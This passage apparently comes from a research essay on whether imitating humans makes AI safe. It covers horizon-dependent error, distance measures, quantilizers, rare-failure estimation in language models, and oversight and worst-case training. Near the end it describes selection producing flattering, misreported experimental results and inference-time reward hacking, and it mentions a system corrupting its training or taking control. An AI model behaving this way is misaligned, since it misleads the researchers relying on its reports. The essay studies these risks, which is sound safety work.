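Rohatgi and colleagues studied what is possible with a reasonable amount of computation for a simple family called autoregressive linear models. In these models, the probability of the next token depends on a weighted sum of fixed features of the text so far, with the same weights at every position. The last layer of a language model is similar, but a language model also learns its features. For this family, they proved under a cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can keep the factor constant as the problem grows. They also found an algorithm with a factor of order $H/K$ for any constant $K$ when there are only two possible tokens. They left open whether an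 efficient algorithm could reach something like $\sqrt H$.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, give an efficient algorithm for models of this kind with two possible tokens and bounded weights. Its factor is of order $\sqrt H$, or of order $d$ if the number of weights $d$ is smaller than $\sqrt H$. They also prove that no efficient algorithm restricted to returning a model from the family can do better than order $\sqrt H$ for every number of weights. The proof assumes, as nearly all computer scientists believe, that some problems with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm, even one that uses random numbers.

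The square root comes from balancing two errors. Let $\alpha$ be, roughly, the share of trajectories that even a good model in the family explains badly. Any one of these can have an effect of order $H$ on the gradient, which is the direction in which training adjusts the model's parameters. The algorithm of Jiang and colleagues gives less weight to such trajectories so that a few of them can't dominate. The reweighted gradient is not reliable enough by itself, so the algorithm adds back a multiple $\tau$ of the ordinary gradient. The reweighted gradient leaves an error of about $\alpha/\tau$, and the ordinary gradient adds about $\tau H \alpha$. These are equal when $\tau = 1/\sqrt H$, and each is then about $\alpha\sqrt H$.

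For a day of 20,000 keystrokes, this would reduce the factor from about 20,000 to about 141, ignoring constants. But the result is for a very simple family of models and doesn't provide a method for training neural networks. The limit also applies only to learners that must return a model from the family. Jiang and colleagues note that a program outside the family could reproduce the hard cases in their proof. They leave open whether efficient learners without this restriction could beat $\sqrt H$ in general.

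### A rare context that distorts a common one

Jiang and colleagues also give an example in which ordinary training fails for a model with a single adjustable number, $\theta$, which ranges from 0 to 1. If the horizon is 10,000, each sequence has 10,000 tokens, and each token can represent the demonstrator's decision to approve or refuse a request. In the common context, the demonstrator approves each request with probability one half. In a rare context, which occurs once in 10,000 sequences, the demonstrator approves every request.

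The model approves each request with probability $\sigma(\theta)$ in the rare context and $\sigma(\theta/100)$ in the common one, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. No value of $\theta$ matches the demonstrator in both contexts. At $\theta = 0$ the model is perfect in the common context and wrong only in the rare one, so its total variation distance from the demonstrator is only about 0.0001. But the log loss is lowest at $\theta = 1$. The table compares these two values of $\theta$, counting only the log loss in excess of a perfect model's.

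| | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ (chosen by training) |
|---|---|---|
| Approval probability, common context | 0.5 | 0.5025 |
| Approval probability, rare context | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| Average excess log loss from common context | 0 | 0.125 |
| Average excess log loss from rare context | 0.693 | 0.313 |
| Total excess log loss | 0.693 | 0.438 |
| Total variation distance from demonstrator | 0.0001 | about 0.2 |

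The rare context has this much influence because the model gets all 10,000 tokens in it wrong in the same way. Their losses add up, which cancels out the context's 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring. The trained model has a small loss on every token in the common context because this reduces the large loss in the rare one.

The model's behaviour in the rare context barely improves. At $\theta = 1$ it approves every request there with probability $0.731^{10{,}000}$, or about $10^{-1360}$. It is still wrong in that context and is now slightly wrong in all the others too.

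In the common context, someone who saw a single decision and had to guess whether it came from the demonstrator or the model would be right 50.1% of the time. Over a whole sequence, however, the model approves 5,025 requests on average and the demonstrator 5,000. The standard deviation is 50, so this shift of half a standard deviation gives a total variation distance of about 0.2. Someone who saw the whole sequence could therefore guess its source correctly 60% of the time. In total variation distance, the model chosen by training is about 2,000 times further from the demonstrator than the best available model is. In squared Hellinger distance, it is about 300 times further.

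The error arises because the model has to use the same number in both contexts, so it can't represent the demonstrator. The usual causes of bad imitation are absent. The data are unlimited, and training finds the log loss's only minimum exactly. Each decision is also independent of the ones before it, so no mistake causes another.

The error is also systematic, because the model's probability of approving is too high in every common sequence. The excess approvals therefore accumulate. Over 100 such sequences, the model approves about 2,500 more requests than the demonstrator would, with a standard deviation of 500. If each of the 10,000 probabilities in a sequence were instead wrong by 0.0025 in a random direction, the errors would nearly cancel, and the expected number of approvals would typically change by about 0.25 instead of 25. The noise assumption is therefore false in this example,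 even though the error on each token is tiny.

The total variation distance in the common context would be the same in either case, because it depends on how far each probability is from one half, not on the direction. A theorem about this distance therefore can't distinguish a model that approves too much from one whose errors cancel. The distance also doesn't measure harm. Twenty-five extra approvals might be unimportant for stationery orders but serious for access to a dangerous pathogen.

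Ordinary training causes this failure. With the same model family and data, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues keeps the squared Hellinger error at order $1/H$.

### Is the choice of distance to blame?

Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor grows with the horizon only because error is measured in Hellinger distance. They instead measure both the imitator's error and the error floor by the KL divergence from the demonstrator's trajectories to the policy's. They prove that, under this measure, the factor for ordinary training can be as close to 1 as one likes, whatever the horizon. The KL divergence between whole trajectories, unlike squared Hellinger distance, is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each step. With unlimited data, it is also exactly what log-loss training minimises.

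In Xu and colleagues' result, the amount of data needed grows with the horizon $H$. The error term for limited data is of order $H \log|\Pi|/n$, and they prove that its growth with $H$ is unavoidable. They consider this a good trade because more data can reduce this term but not the approximation factor. However, the amount of data could be large. With a million policies, 20,000 keystrokes a day and a 1% chance that the bound fails, reducing the term to 0.01 would take about 37 million recorded days if all the constants in the bound were 1.

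The two sets of theorems are consistent because they compare the imitator with different floors. In the example with the requests, the lowest KL divergence in the family is 0.438. Training reaches it exactly, so by this measure nothing has gone wrong. But a KL divergence of 0.438 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.47, while the family contains a model with a total variation distance of 0.0001. The safety argument bounds the risk of disaster by total variation or Hellinger distance, so matching the KL floor to within a factor of 1 is not very reassuring if that floor is high. The theorem is useful if the floor is low. With enough data, a KL floor of 0.0002 would limit the total variation distance to about 0.01.

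Rohatgi and colleagues describe another way to avoid the problem, based on a theorem of Foster and colleagues. If some policy in the class is close to the demonstrator in chi-squared divergence, ordinary training has no error that grows with the horizon. This divergence is

$$\chi^2(P^{\pi^\star} \,\|\, P^{\pi}) = \mathbb{E}_{P^{\pi^\star}}\!\left[\frac{P^{\pi^\star}}{P^{\pi}}\right] - 1.$$

The divergence is the demonstrator's probability for a trajectory divided by the policy's, averaged over the demonstrator's trajectories, minus 1. If some policy gives every possible day at least 99% of the probability that the researcher gives it, the divergence is at most about 0.01. The learned policy's squared Hellinger error is then at most a constant times this divergence, plus the term for limited data.

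This condition is demanding because the average can become enormous if the policy gives far too little probability to even one kind of trajectory. In the example with the requests, the model with $\theta = 0$ gives the rare sequence a probability of $2^{-10{,}000}$, and the chi-squared divergence is about $10^{3006}$, so the condition excludes that problematic case. The condition would be very hard to verify for a network that copies a person, since the trajectories that matter most may be too rare to appear in the recordings.

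### The size of the floor

A low approximation factor helps only if the best policy in the class also has low error. Suppose that policy differs from the researcher by a squared Hellinger distance of 0.0001 at every keystroke. Over a day of 20,000 keystrokes, the squared distance is about 1.26 out of a possible 2, which is too large to give a useful bound on disasters. Keeping the day's squared distance to 0.01 would require a difference of about 0.0000005 at each keystroke.

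The floor for a real network copying a real person over a long task is probably high. Rohatgi and colleagues question whether this way of measuring misspecification is meaningful for training language models on text, and ask for one that still gives guarantees when the floor is large. Even the constant-factor theorem would not establish that such an imitator is safe. The theorems about growing factors don't establish that it is dangerous either, because most of the distance might come from typing habits and choices between synonyms.

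Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that can't fully copy its demonstrator has to act in the environment, beyond studying recordings, to find out which of its errors are harmful. They imagine a robot arm that can bring a peg close to a hole as a person would, but can't insert it as skilfully because it has no sense of touch. Copying the person's approach more exactly would not help. The robot might do better with a different route that it can complete.

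They therefore let the learner practise, and recommend starting some of the practice from situations in the human's demonstrations and some from situations that a good policy within the learner's abilities would reach. In simulated movement tasks, this gave better results than starting only from the human's situations. Practice is a reasonable way to discover that a robot drops pegs, but a much worse way to discover that an imitator destroys data or releases something dangerous. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite safety as one reason to keep practice to a minimum.

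## Which kind of closeness to a human would keep rare disasters rare?

An imitator can be close to a human in several senses, most of which still allow a rare disaster. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, which includes replies from Christiano, Yudkowsky (2018) asked which sense Christiano was relying on. Christiano had proposed having many imitations of a person work together on problems too hard for one person, then training a new system to imitate the whole group.

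Yudkowsky liked exact imitation because it avoids a problem the essay calls "X-and-only-X". It is easy to reward a system for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to reward it for a program that does only that, and doesn't also use the computer's memory to send mobile phone signals. The output of an exact imitation of a person has only the properties that the person's own output would have. But exact imitation is hard. Yudkowsky thought it harder to build a Go program whose play a scholar could not tell apart from the master Shusaku's than to build one that beats Shusaku. So the practical question was how quickly the protection disappears as the imitation becomes less exact, and Yudkowsky considered three ways it might be inexact.

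Yudkowsky expected that keeping the imitator's outputs always within a short distance of the person's would give very little protection against a clever adversary who can choose the differences. Small differences can be disastrous even without an adversary. In the laboratory, adding a single space to `rm -r data/old`, which deletes one old folder, gives `rm -r data /old`, which deletes all the data.

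Suppose we know that the imitator behaves exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky thought this would be a pretty good guarantee. Such an imitator might answer many questions differently from Christiano, so its total variation distance from him could be large. It would still be fairly safe, because we would know what kind of errors it makes, and they don't include hiding a phone transmitter in a puzzle solver. It might make more honest mistakes than Christiano would. A bigger problem is that no known training method guarantees that an imitator will make only this kind of error.

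Finally, suppose a human judge can't tell the imitator from a person. Yudkowsky thought this would give no protection against any harmful property the judge can't detect. Even a perfect judge would not be enough to rule out very rare disasters. If the total variation distance between a person's days and the imitator's is 0.001, such a judge is right barely more than half the time, yet the imitator could still cause a disaster on one day in a thousand.

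Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve the problem, but thought it implausible and did not want to depend on it. Christiano expected imperfect imitators to "mess up all over the place" and wanted a design in which their lower ability would not make them dangerous. The plan depended instead on informed oversight and training for the worst case. In informed oversight, a smarter system with some access to the imitator's internal workings checks whether an action has a hidden harmful purpose. Training for the worst case means searching for situations in which the imitator is especially likely to behave badly, proving that it won't behave badly, or understanding its internals well enough to see why it won't. Christiano called both problems hard, and said that a convincing argument that either was impossible to solve would largely defeat the approach.

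Neither of them, then, thought that a small distance from a human was enough by itself.

### What an average hides

Worst-case training is a separate problem because ordinary training minimises average loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026) note in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that this leaves language models prone to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. Ordinary testing also relies on averages, so it can miss these outputs.

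Call a situation high-stakes if a single wrong action in it can do irreversible harm. Take again an imitator that goes wrong only in high-stakes situations, and does so every time. If one step in a million is high-stakes, its error rate is one in a million. The chance that a test of 100,000 steps includes no high-stakes step is

$$(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 0.905,$$

so the imitator passes the test about 90% of the time. In ten million steps of real work it meets about ten high-stakes situations and gets all of them wrong. For the researcher's imitator, at 20,000 keystrokes a day, the test would last five days and the ten million steps would take 500.

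An imitator that made equally many errors at random moments would get a high-stakes step wrong only about once in a trillion steps, so it would be a million times less dangerous despite having the same average error.

A longer test helps, but slowly. To conclude with 95% confidence that an error rate is below $r$, a tester needs about $3/r$ steps without an error. A rate of one in a million requires three million steps, or 150 working days, and a rate of one in a billion requires three billion steps, or 150,000 working days. Many copies could share the work, but the result would apply only if high-stakes situations came up in the test as often as in real use and looked the same. Testers can recreate dangerous situations they already know about, and the imitator described above would fail at the first one, but they can't do this for situations nobody has thought of.

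Comparing the imitator's predictions with fresh human behaviour is not obviously quicker. Yudkowsky imagined a predictor that takes 0.0001% of the probability from messages a human might send and gives it to harmful ones. Each real message multiplies the odds in favour of this predictor by only 0.999999. From even odds, it takes about seven million messages to reach 1,000 to 1 against it. In the scheme he and Christiano were discussing, each of these samples required a person to think for a day. Christiano guessed that a cleverer method could reject each bad predictor with a small, fixed number of samples, but did not describe one.

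### Additive bounds and ratio bounds

The inequality behind the safety argument is additive, because it limits the imitator's risk to the human's risk plus a distance. A ratio bound instead limits the imitator's risk to a multiple of the human's:

$$P_{\text{imi}}(E) \le R \cdot P_{\text{dem}}(E) \quad \text{for every event } E.$$

These guarantees limit the risk of a rare disaster to very different degrees. Suppose the human has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one each day. The table gives the highest probability each guarantee allows for the imitator.

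| Guarantee about the imitator's days | Highest disaster probability it permits |
|---|---|
| Total variation distance of at most 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| Squared Hellinger distance of at most 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence from human to imitator of at most 0.001 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| KL divergence from imitator to human of at most 0.001 | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Ratio bound with $R = 100$ | 1 in 10 million |

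Behaviour cloning reduces the KL divergence from human to imitator, which hardly penalises actions that the human almost never takes. Those actions increase it only by taking probability away from normal actions. The KL divergence from imitator to human penalises them more directly, because it is an average over what the imitator does. But this penalty depends on the logarithm of how many times more likely the imitator is than the human to take the action, and the natural logarithm of a billion is only about 21.

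A ratio bound also rules out anything the human would never do. The cautious imitator that asks for help has such a bound on each action if the models it keeps include the human's true policy.

Ratio bounds are hard to obtain for other imitators because the ratios multiply at each step. If every keystroke is at most $1+\epsilon$ times as likely under the imitator as under the researcher, the bound for a day of 20,000 keystrokes is $(1+\epsilon)^{20{,}000}$. To keep that below 100, $\epsilon$ must be at most 0.00023. The careless typist, who makes typos in 1.5% of keystrokes instead of 1%, is far outside this limit.

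One could require the ratio bound only for disasters. The typist would then pass, as long as typos don't help cause disasters. The safety argument needs only this, but someone would have to say which events count as disasters and find out how likely each one is when the human acts.

Nobody can directly measure the probability that a person would have taken an action they did not take. Even if both the person's and the imitator's probabilities were available, sampling would not establish a bound on their ratio. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) work with pairs of language models, for which a computer can calculate the exact probability of any given text. They point out that the largest ratios can belong to texts that never appear in the sample, so every observed ratio can be moderate while some unseen ratio is enormous.

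### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016) describes a way to use a ratio bound. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution over actions, such as those a human might take, and a score for how useful each action seems. An ordinary optimiser takes the highest-scoring action, however strange. A quantilizer keeps the top-scoring actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the base distribution's probability, then picks one at random in proportion to its original probability. With $q = 0.01$, it behaves like a human on one of the best-scoring 1% of occasions.

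Keeping a fraction $q$ of the probability and rescaling it to 1 multiplies the probability of each action by at most $1/q$. Writing $Q$ for the quantilizer's distribution, we have

$$Q(E) \le \frac{P_{\text{base}}(E)}{q}.$$

If the base distribution is a real human whose chance of disaster is one in a billion, the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten million, even if the score wrongly ranks the disastrous action first. The same reasoning applies to any kind of harm, so the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times the human's. The designer can decide in advance how much extra risk to accept in return for better performance.

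The guarantee covers a single choice. If the quantilizer picks a plan for the whole day at once, the factor is 100, but if it makes a separate choice at each of ten stages, the factor can reach $100^{10}$, which makes the guarantee useless.

In practice, though, the base distribution would be a learned imitator, because a machine can't draw thousands of samples from a real person. If all we know is that the imitator's total variation distance from the human is 0.001, the bound becomes

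$$Q(E) \le \frac{P_{\text{dem}}(E) + 0.001}{0.01} \approx 0.1.$$

The permitted risk has risen from one in ten million to one in ten. The quantilizer reaches the higher risk if the imitator takes disastrous actions 0.1% of the time and all of them score in the top 1%. The human's extremely low risk no longer makes any difference, because the imitation error is a million times larger and the quantilizer multiplies that error too.

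If the imitator had its own ratio bound of 100, the combined factor would be 10,000 and the risk would be at most one in 100,000. So a quantilizer needs a base distribution that already has a ratio bound relative to the human, because it can't turn an additive bound into one.

### Measuring failures too rare to see

Since bounds based on distance are so loose, it might be better to measure the imitator's own probability of failure. Researchers have recently developed methods that do this for language models, and have tested them on small models or on chat models that developers trained further after the imitation stage. The results are therefore better evidence about the methods than about how often an imitator of a human would fail.

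Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave 313 harmful requests to five chat models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it chose the most likely word at each point, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when they sampled 10,000 answers to each.

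An automatic judge decided which answers were harmful, and with so many samples even rare mistakes matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would get at least one false flag in 10,000 samples. But only 17.9% of requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, had any answer flagged in 10,000 samples, so the judge's false alarm rate was probably below one in 10,000, at least for that model.

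Sampling 10,000 answers to every request takes a lot of computation, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, drew samples from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change. For example, if a harmful answer has a probability of one in 100 under the unsafe version and one in a million under the original, each appearance counts as one ten-thousandth of a failure. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling. About 500 were enough for probabilities around one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only about a 5% chance of containing a failure.

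Yang and colleagues estimated the probabilities of much rarer events by training the altered version. Their method adjusts the model's weights to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. They tested it mainly on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2. Most of the events were the appearance of a particular word in a short text, and for these they could calculate the true probability from the model's next-word predictions. At a probability of one in a billion, ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion runs for an error of 10%. After training on 38,400 sampled texts, the new method needed only 128 more for each estimate. For GPT-2 events with probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million, 95% of the estimates were typically within a factor of about 15 of the truth.

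A factor of 15 is good enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a million. But an unusual word appearing is a much simpler event than a database being destroyed. Yang and colleagues say that evaluation on realistic failures remains difficult because nobody has reliable true values to compare with. Their method also needs a signal that points towards the failure, such as the probability of issuing a delete command. If the signal misses some of the ways the failure can happen, the estimate can be far too low with no visible warning.

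Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, estimate the rate of rare failures without altering the model. Their method pauses partway through generating a batch of answers, copies those that seem to be heading towards a failure, drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that the estimate remains correct on average. They tested it on a small story-writing model that wrote a toxic story about 1.24 times in 100,000. With 14,336 samples per run, the best versions of the method gave averages within 1% to 4% of that rate.

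This agreement is partly luck. The reference figure came from about a million ordinary samples, which would have included only about 13 toxic stories, so it is uncertain by more than a quarter. Estimates from individual runs also had a spread of about 2 in 100,000, which is larger than the probability they were estimating. On Llama-3.1-8B, the errors were 14% to 26%, for failures that occurred between 0.25% and 4% of the time.

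If someone recognises a new kind of harm after the test, testers using the method of Liu and colleagues can count the same samples again under a wider definition, because all of them come from the original model. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for toxicity in one experiment, their method's errors stayed between about 1% and 14%. The errors of two rival methods rose from under 8% to about 60%, because those methods had concentrated on the original target.

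Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) take another approach, from statistical physics, in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model rewrite the rest, and tend to keep changes that make the text more unusual. When Yang and colleagues tried this method on their own events, they found no examples of those rarer than about one in 100,000.

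### Rare situations

These four methods all start from a fixed request and look for rare answers. The imitator that fails in every high-stakes state has a different problem, because those states are rare but its failure in them is certain.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such cases from a few hundred test requests. For each request, they estimate the probability $p$ that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then look at how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of requests increases. If $Q(n)$ is the level that only one request in $n$ exceeds, they assume that for large $n$

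$$-\log\big(-\log Q(n)\big) = c + d\log n,$$

and fit the constants $c$ and $d$ to the ten most dangerous requests in the test.

So every tenfold increase in $n$ multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. Suppose that one request in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. Then $-\log Q$ falls from 13.8 to 9.2, so the factor is two thirds. Two more tenfold increases bring it to about 4.1. The forecast is that one request in 100,000 has a failure probability above about 1.7%, which is far higher than any the testers have seen.

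In tests on dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when the forecast used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000. The method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the requests.

These forecasts are useful, but they cover at most a 1,000-fold increase in scale, and the test requests came from the same source as the later ones. They also work only if failures become more likely gradually. If many requests bring the model somewhat closer to failure, the worst of a thousand can help predict the worst of a million. But the imitator in the example never fails in ordinary situations and always fails in high-stakes ones, so a test without a high-stakes situation provides no trend to extrapolate.

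Parulekar and Liu also study rare inputs, estimating how likely a random input is to make a particular word a small model's top prediction. The probabilities range from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Some methods search for such inputs and give an estimate of exactly zero when they find none. Another method uses the model's internal activity and tends to overestimate the probability. Parulekar and Liu's own method often did best when they penalised overestimates and underestimates equally, but the method that overestimates could do better when they penalised underestimates much more heavily. For an irreversible disaster, it seems right to prefer the overestimate.

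Each of these methods needs someone to define the failure first. The argument from resemblance was attractive partly because it seemed to cover disasters that nobody had listed, which an imitator would avoid because humans do. Direct measurement can check for listed disasters, but it can't show that an imitator would avoid unlisted ones.

### When the average is enough

Some tasks don't require a guarantee about rare events. In *low stakes alignment*, Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that we care only about average behaviour over a long period. That period must be much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. The system must also be unable to corrupt its training or take control before people can correct it.

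Christiano makes this precise with three quantities. Let $\rho$ be the most that one decision can cost, $k$ the number of decisions that pass before the system can learn from its mistakes, and $T$ the total number of decisions. The aim is for the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as it should, to be at most of order

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

Suppose a decision can cost at most one dollar, retraining takes 100 decisions, and the system makes 100 million decisions. Ignoring constants, the loss is a million dollars, or one cent per decision. If a single decision could destroy a laboratory worth a billion dollars, the formula would give a loss of a million times the laboratory's value, so the guarantee would be useless.

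Researchers have proved bounds of this form for a simple class of learning problems. Christiano argues informally that something similar should hold for neural networks. If so, an imitator in a low-stakes setting can safely make mistakes in unfamiliar situations, because each mistake does little harm and further training corrects it. It is then reasonable to measure average imitation error.

A researcher makes both low-stakes and high-stakes decisions in a working day. Most keystrokes are easy to undo, but it is hard to undo sending an email or deleting the only copy of a dataset. A backup would make that deletion a low-stakes mistake. The recordings may not show which decisions are high-stakes, because a careful researcher rarely makes the mistakes that would reveal how bad the consequences are.

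Hanslope and Aitchison (2023), in *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, studied this problem in a small grid world with a cliff along one edge. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers from a person's behaviour what they want and want to avoid. With 10,000 demonstrations, a standard method learned that the cliff was bad but greatly underestimated how bad. They then let the demonstrator accept a penalty in exchange for extra care, which made each move more reliable, and recorded how much care the demonstrator took. With this information, their method needed only ten games by a human player to recover the severity of the fall. The task was tiny, and the player was one of the two researchers and entered the level of care explicitly. Still, keystroke recordings might contain a similar signal, since people often pause and reread before they confirm something irreversible.

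Christiano doesn't claim that low-stakes settings are safe. In a world with so many safeguards that any large change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days, no single decision by an AI system could do much harm. But if people did not understand what the system was doing, those small steps could still add up to make things worse.

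## What if the errors all push the same way?

How much damage small errors do depends largely on whether they cancel. Imagine that the researcher's imitator is estimating the strength of a drug, and that each of 10,000 small decisions, such as whether to discard an odd measurement, moves the estimate by 0.01. If every move is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the rest, the typical total error is

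$$0.01 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 1.$$

If every move is upward, the total is $0.01 \times 10{,}000 = 100$.

Even a slight bias matters over a long run. Adding a constant upward push of 0.001 to the random moves shifts the final estimate by 10, while the random moves still contribute about 1. A bias of size $b$ overtakes noise of size $s$ after about $(s/b)^2$ steps, which is 100 here. Before that point, the bias is hard to distinguish from chance by checking the total. The model that approved slightly too many requests because of a rare context had this kind of error.

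A steady push produces a bounded error only if something pulls the trajectory back, and pulls harder the further it has strayed. If each step removes a fraction $k$ of the accumulated error $x_t$, then

$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\,x_t + b + \text{noise},$$

and the average error levels off at $b/k$. With $k = 0.01$, a push of 0.001 per step leads to an average error of 0.1, and a push of 0.01 leads to 1 instead of 100.

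Lane markings give a driver this kind of pull, and remeasuring a reference sample would give the researcher one. Since the recordings include the researcher's corrections, a good imitator will copy some of them. But an imitator that checks today's estimate only against yesterday's gets no pull, because yesterday's estimate has drifted too. The recordings also only show how to correct errors of the sizes the researcher made.

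### The robot that always fails

An imitator that lacks one of the human's abilities has to do something else, and its training objective determines what. Christiano's main example in *Against mimicry* is a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot needs about ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does.

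We want the robot to stack the blocks slowly. Christiano points out that by many natural measures, the best copy of the person is a robot that fails every time. The table compares that robot with one that fails as often as the person and stacks slowly the rest of the time.

| Measure | Fails 5% of the time | Always fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that robot and person do the same thing | 0.25% | 5% |
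| Total variation distance | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1.90 | 1.55 |
| KL divergence from robot to person | infinite | 3.0 |
| KL divergence from person to robot | infinite | infinite |

For a robot that fails with probability $f$, the KL divergence from robot to person is

$$f\log\frac{f}{0.05} + (1-f)\log\frac{1-f}{0}.$$

The person never stacks slowly, so the second term is infinite unless $f = 1$. When $f = 1$, only $\log 20$, or about 3.0, remains. Any robot that sometimes succeeds is infinitely far from the person by this measure.

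Christiano also says that the failing robot would be the hardest to tell apart from the person. That is true by some measures, but not by total variation, which is the same for both robots. A judge who sees one trial can therefore guess its source correctly 97.5% of the time with either robot.

In general, an imitator that can take only some of the human's actions minimizes its KL divergence to the human by taking those actions in the same relative proportions as the human does. The robot therefore copies the person's failures, the only trials it can reproduce. If the person stacked slowly once in a million trials, the best robot would do so about once in 50,000 and fail the rest of the time. Similarly, an imitator that can't write the researcher's correct proofs but can write the researcher's occasional wrong ones would minimize KL divergence by writing only wrong ones.

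These errors always push the imitator towards whatever the human does badly and the imitator can match. Christiano concludes that we have no guarantee that a real imitator will do only what its user would do. He adds that we don't even want such a guarantee, because the user never does what we want the imitator to do.

### Would good prediction avoid this?

In the discussion under *Just Imitate Humans?*, Cohen replied that the imitator should approximate optimal prediction, updating its beliefs about the human by Bayes' rule. This amounts to minimising the KL divergence from the human to the imitator. Cohen granted that an imitator with too little data or a bad approximation could fail as the robot does, but expected it to learn every human ability it "can" learn. Cohen added that wanting the imitator simply to solve the task is "just a wish for safe AGI".

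In the block example, this divergence is infinite for every robot, because no robot ever stacks quickly. A small change makes it informative. Let the robot's attempts to stack come out fast one time in 1,000, while its deliberate failures never do. The best robot then maximises

$$0.95\log(1-f) + 0.05\log f,$$

which happens at $f = 0.05$. This robot tries to stack 95% of the time and almost always succeeds slowly, which is what we wanted. But the result depends on the accidents. If the robot were equally likely to produce a fast stack whatever it attempted, trying would bring it no closer to the person, and the best copy would again always try to fail.

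Cohen's choice of divergence can also do harm. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) describes a racing driver who sometimes passes an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right. Behaviour cloning minimises the divergence that Cohen recommends. If the learner can represent only a bell curve of fixed width around a single steering angle, its best fit is centred between the two sides, and it drives into the obstacle. Minimising the KL divergence from learner to driver would make it pick one side. A language model can avoid this particular problem because it can give two tokens a probability of one half each and none to a compromise between them.

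A harder case for Cohen's reply is a learner that predicts as well as its information allows. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) describes a game called Poisoned Doors. In a version with four doors, one door needs a code and has a reward of 1 behind it. The other three open without a code. One of them, chosen at random, has a reward of 2, and the other two each have a penalty of 2. The expert knows which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it. The imitator doesn't know, so it opens one of the three at random and loses 2/3 of a point on average. Entering the code would safely earn 1 point, but the imitator never learns to do it because the expert never does.

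Weihs and colleagues prove that perfect training produces this result. If the model class contains every policy that depends only on what the imitator observes, the trained imitator's policy is the average of the expert's policies over all the situations the imitator can't tell apart. The imitator has learned everything it "can" learn in Cohen's sense, and it opens only doors that the expert sometimes opens, but the expert chooses among them using information the imitator can't observe.

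The forum post *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* concludes more generally that a model with less information than the person it copies will ask questions only as often as that person did. The model then in effect guesses the missing information and, without warning, acts as confidently as if it had observed that information. An imitator that knows more than the person has the opposite bias and gathers information it doesn't need, which is usually less dangerous. The researcher's imitator, which misses every conversation across the room, would tend to check too little.

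Collecting the data differently might avoid much of this. Cohen's post proposes putting a group of people in a house with a computer, showing them images, videos and files, and recording what they type in response. The imitator would then receive most of the information the people had. But equal information isn't always enough. *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* gives the example of a model that is worse at mental arithmetic than the person it imitates, yet uses a calculator only as often as that person does. Cohen's reply is therefore strongest when the imitator matches the human in both information and ability, which recordings of ordinary office work would not ensure.

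### Choosing the best of many

Christiano says the obvious response to the block problem is to reward the robot for stacking blocks. Developers do something similar with language models, by choosing the best of several answers or by reinforcement learning. Rewards can correct some of the errors described so far. For example, an overconfident model gets lower rewards, so training on rewards encourages more checking. But selecting for high scores can also push errors in one direction when they previously had no consistent direction.

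Take an imitator of the researcher that spends 1% of its probability on things the researcher would never do. Half of these make an experiment's results look better than they should, and half make them look worse, so on average they make no difference. Now let the imitator write 100 reports, and keep the one with the most impressive results. If a flattering error always beats honest work, the chance that the chosen report contains one is

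$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39.$$

The unflattering errors have almost disappeared, while the flattering ones have risen from 0.5% of reports to 40%. Selection also can't recover good actions that the imitator never takes, because they never appear among the samples.

The score may have errors of its own, and choosing the report with the highest score favors reports whose scores are too high. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. If 100 reports are equally good and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the highest score is too high by about 2.5 on average.

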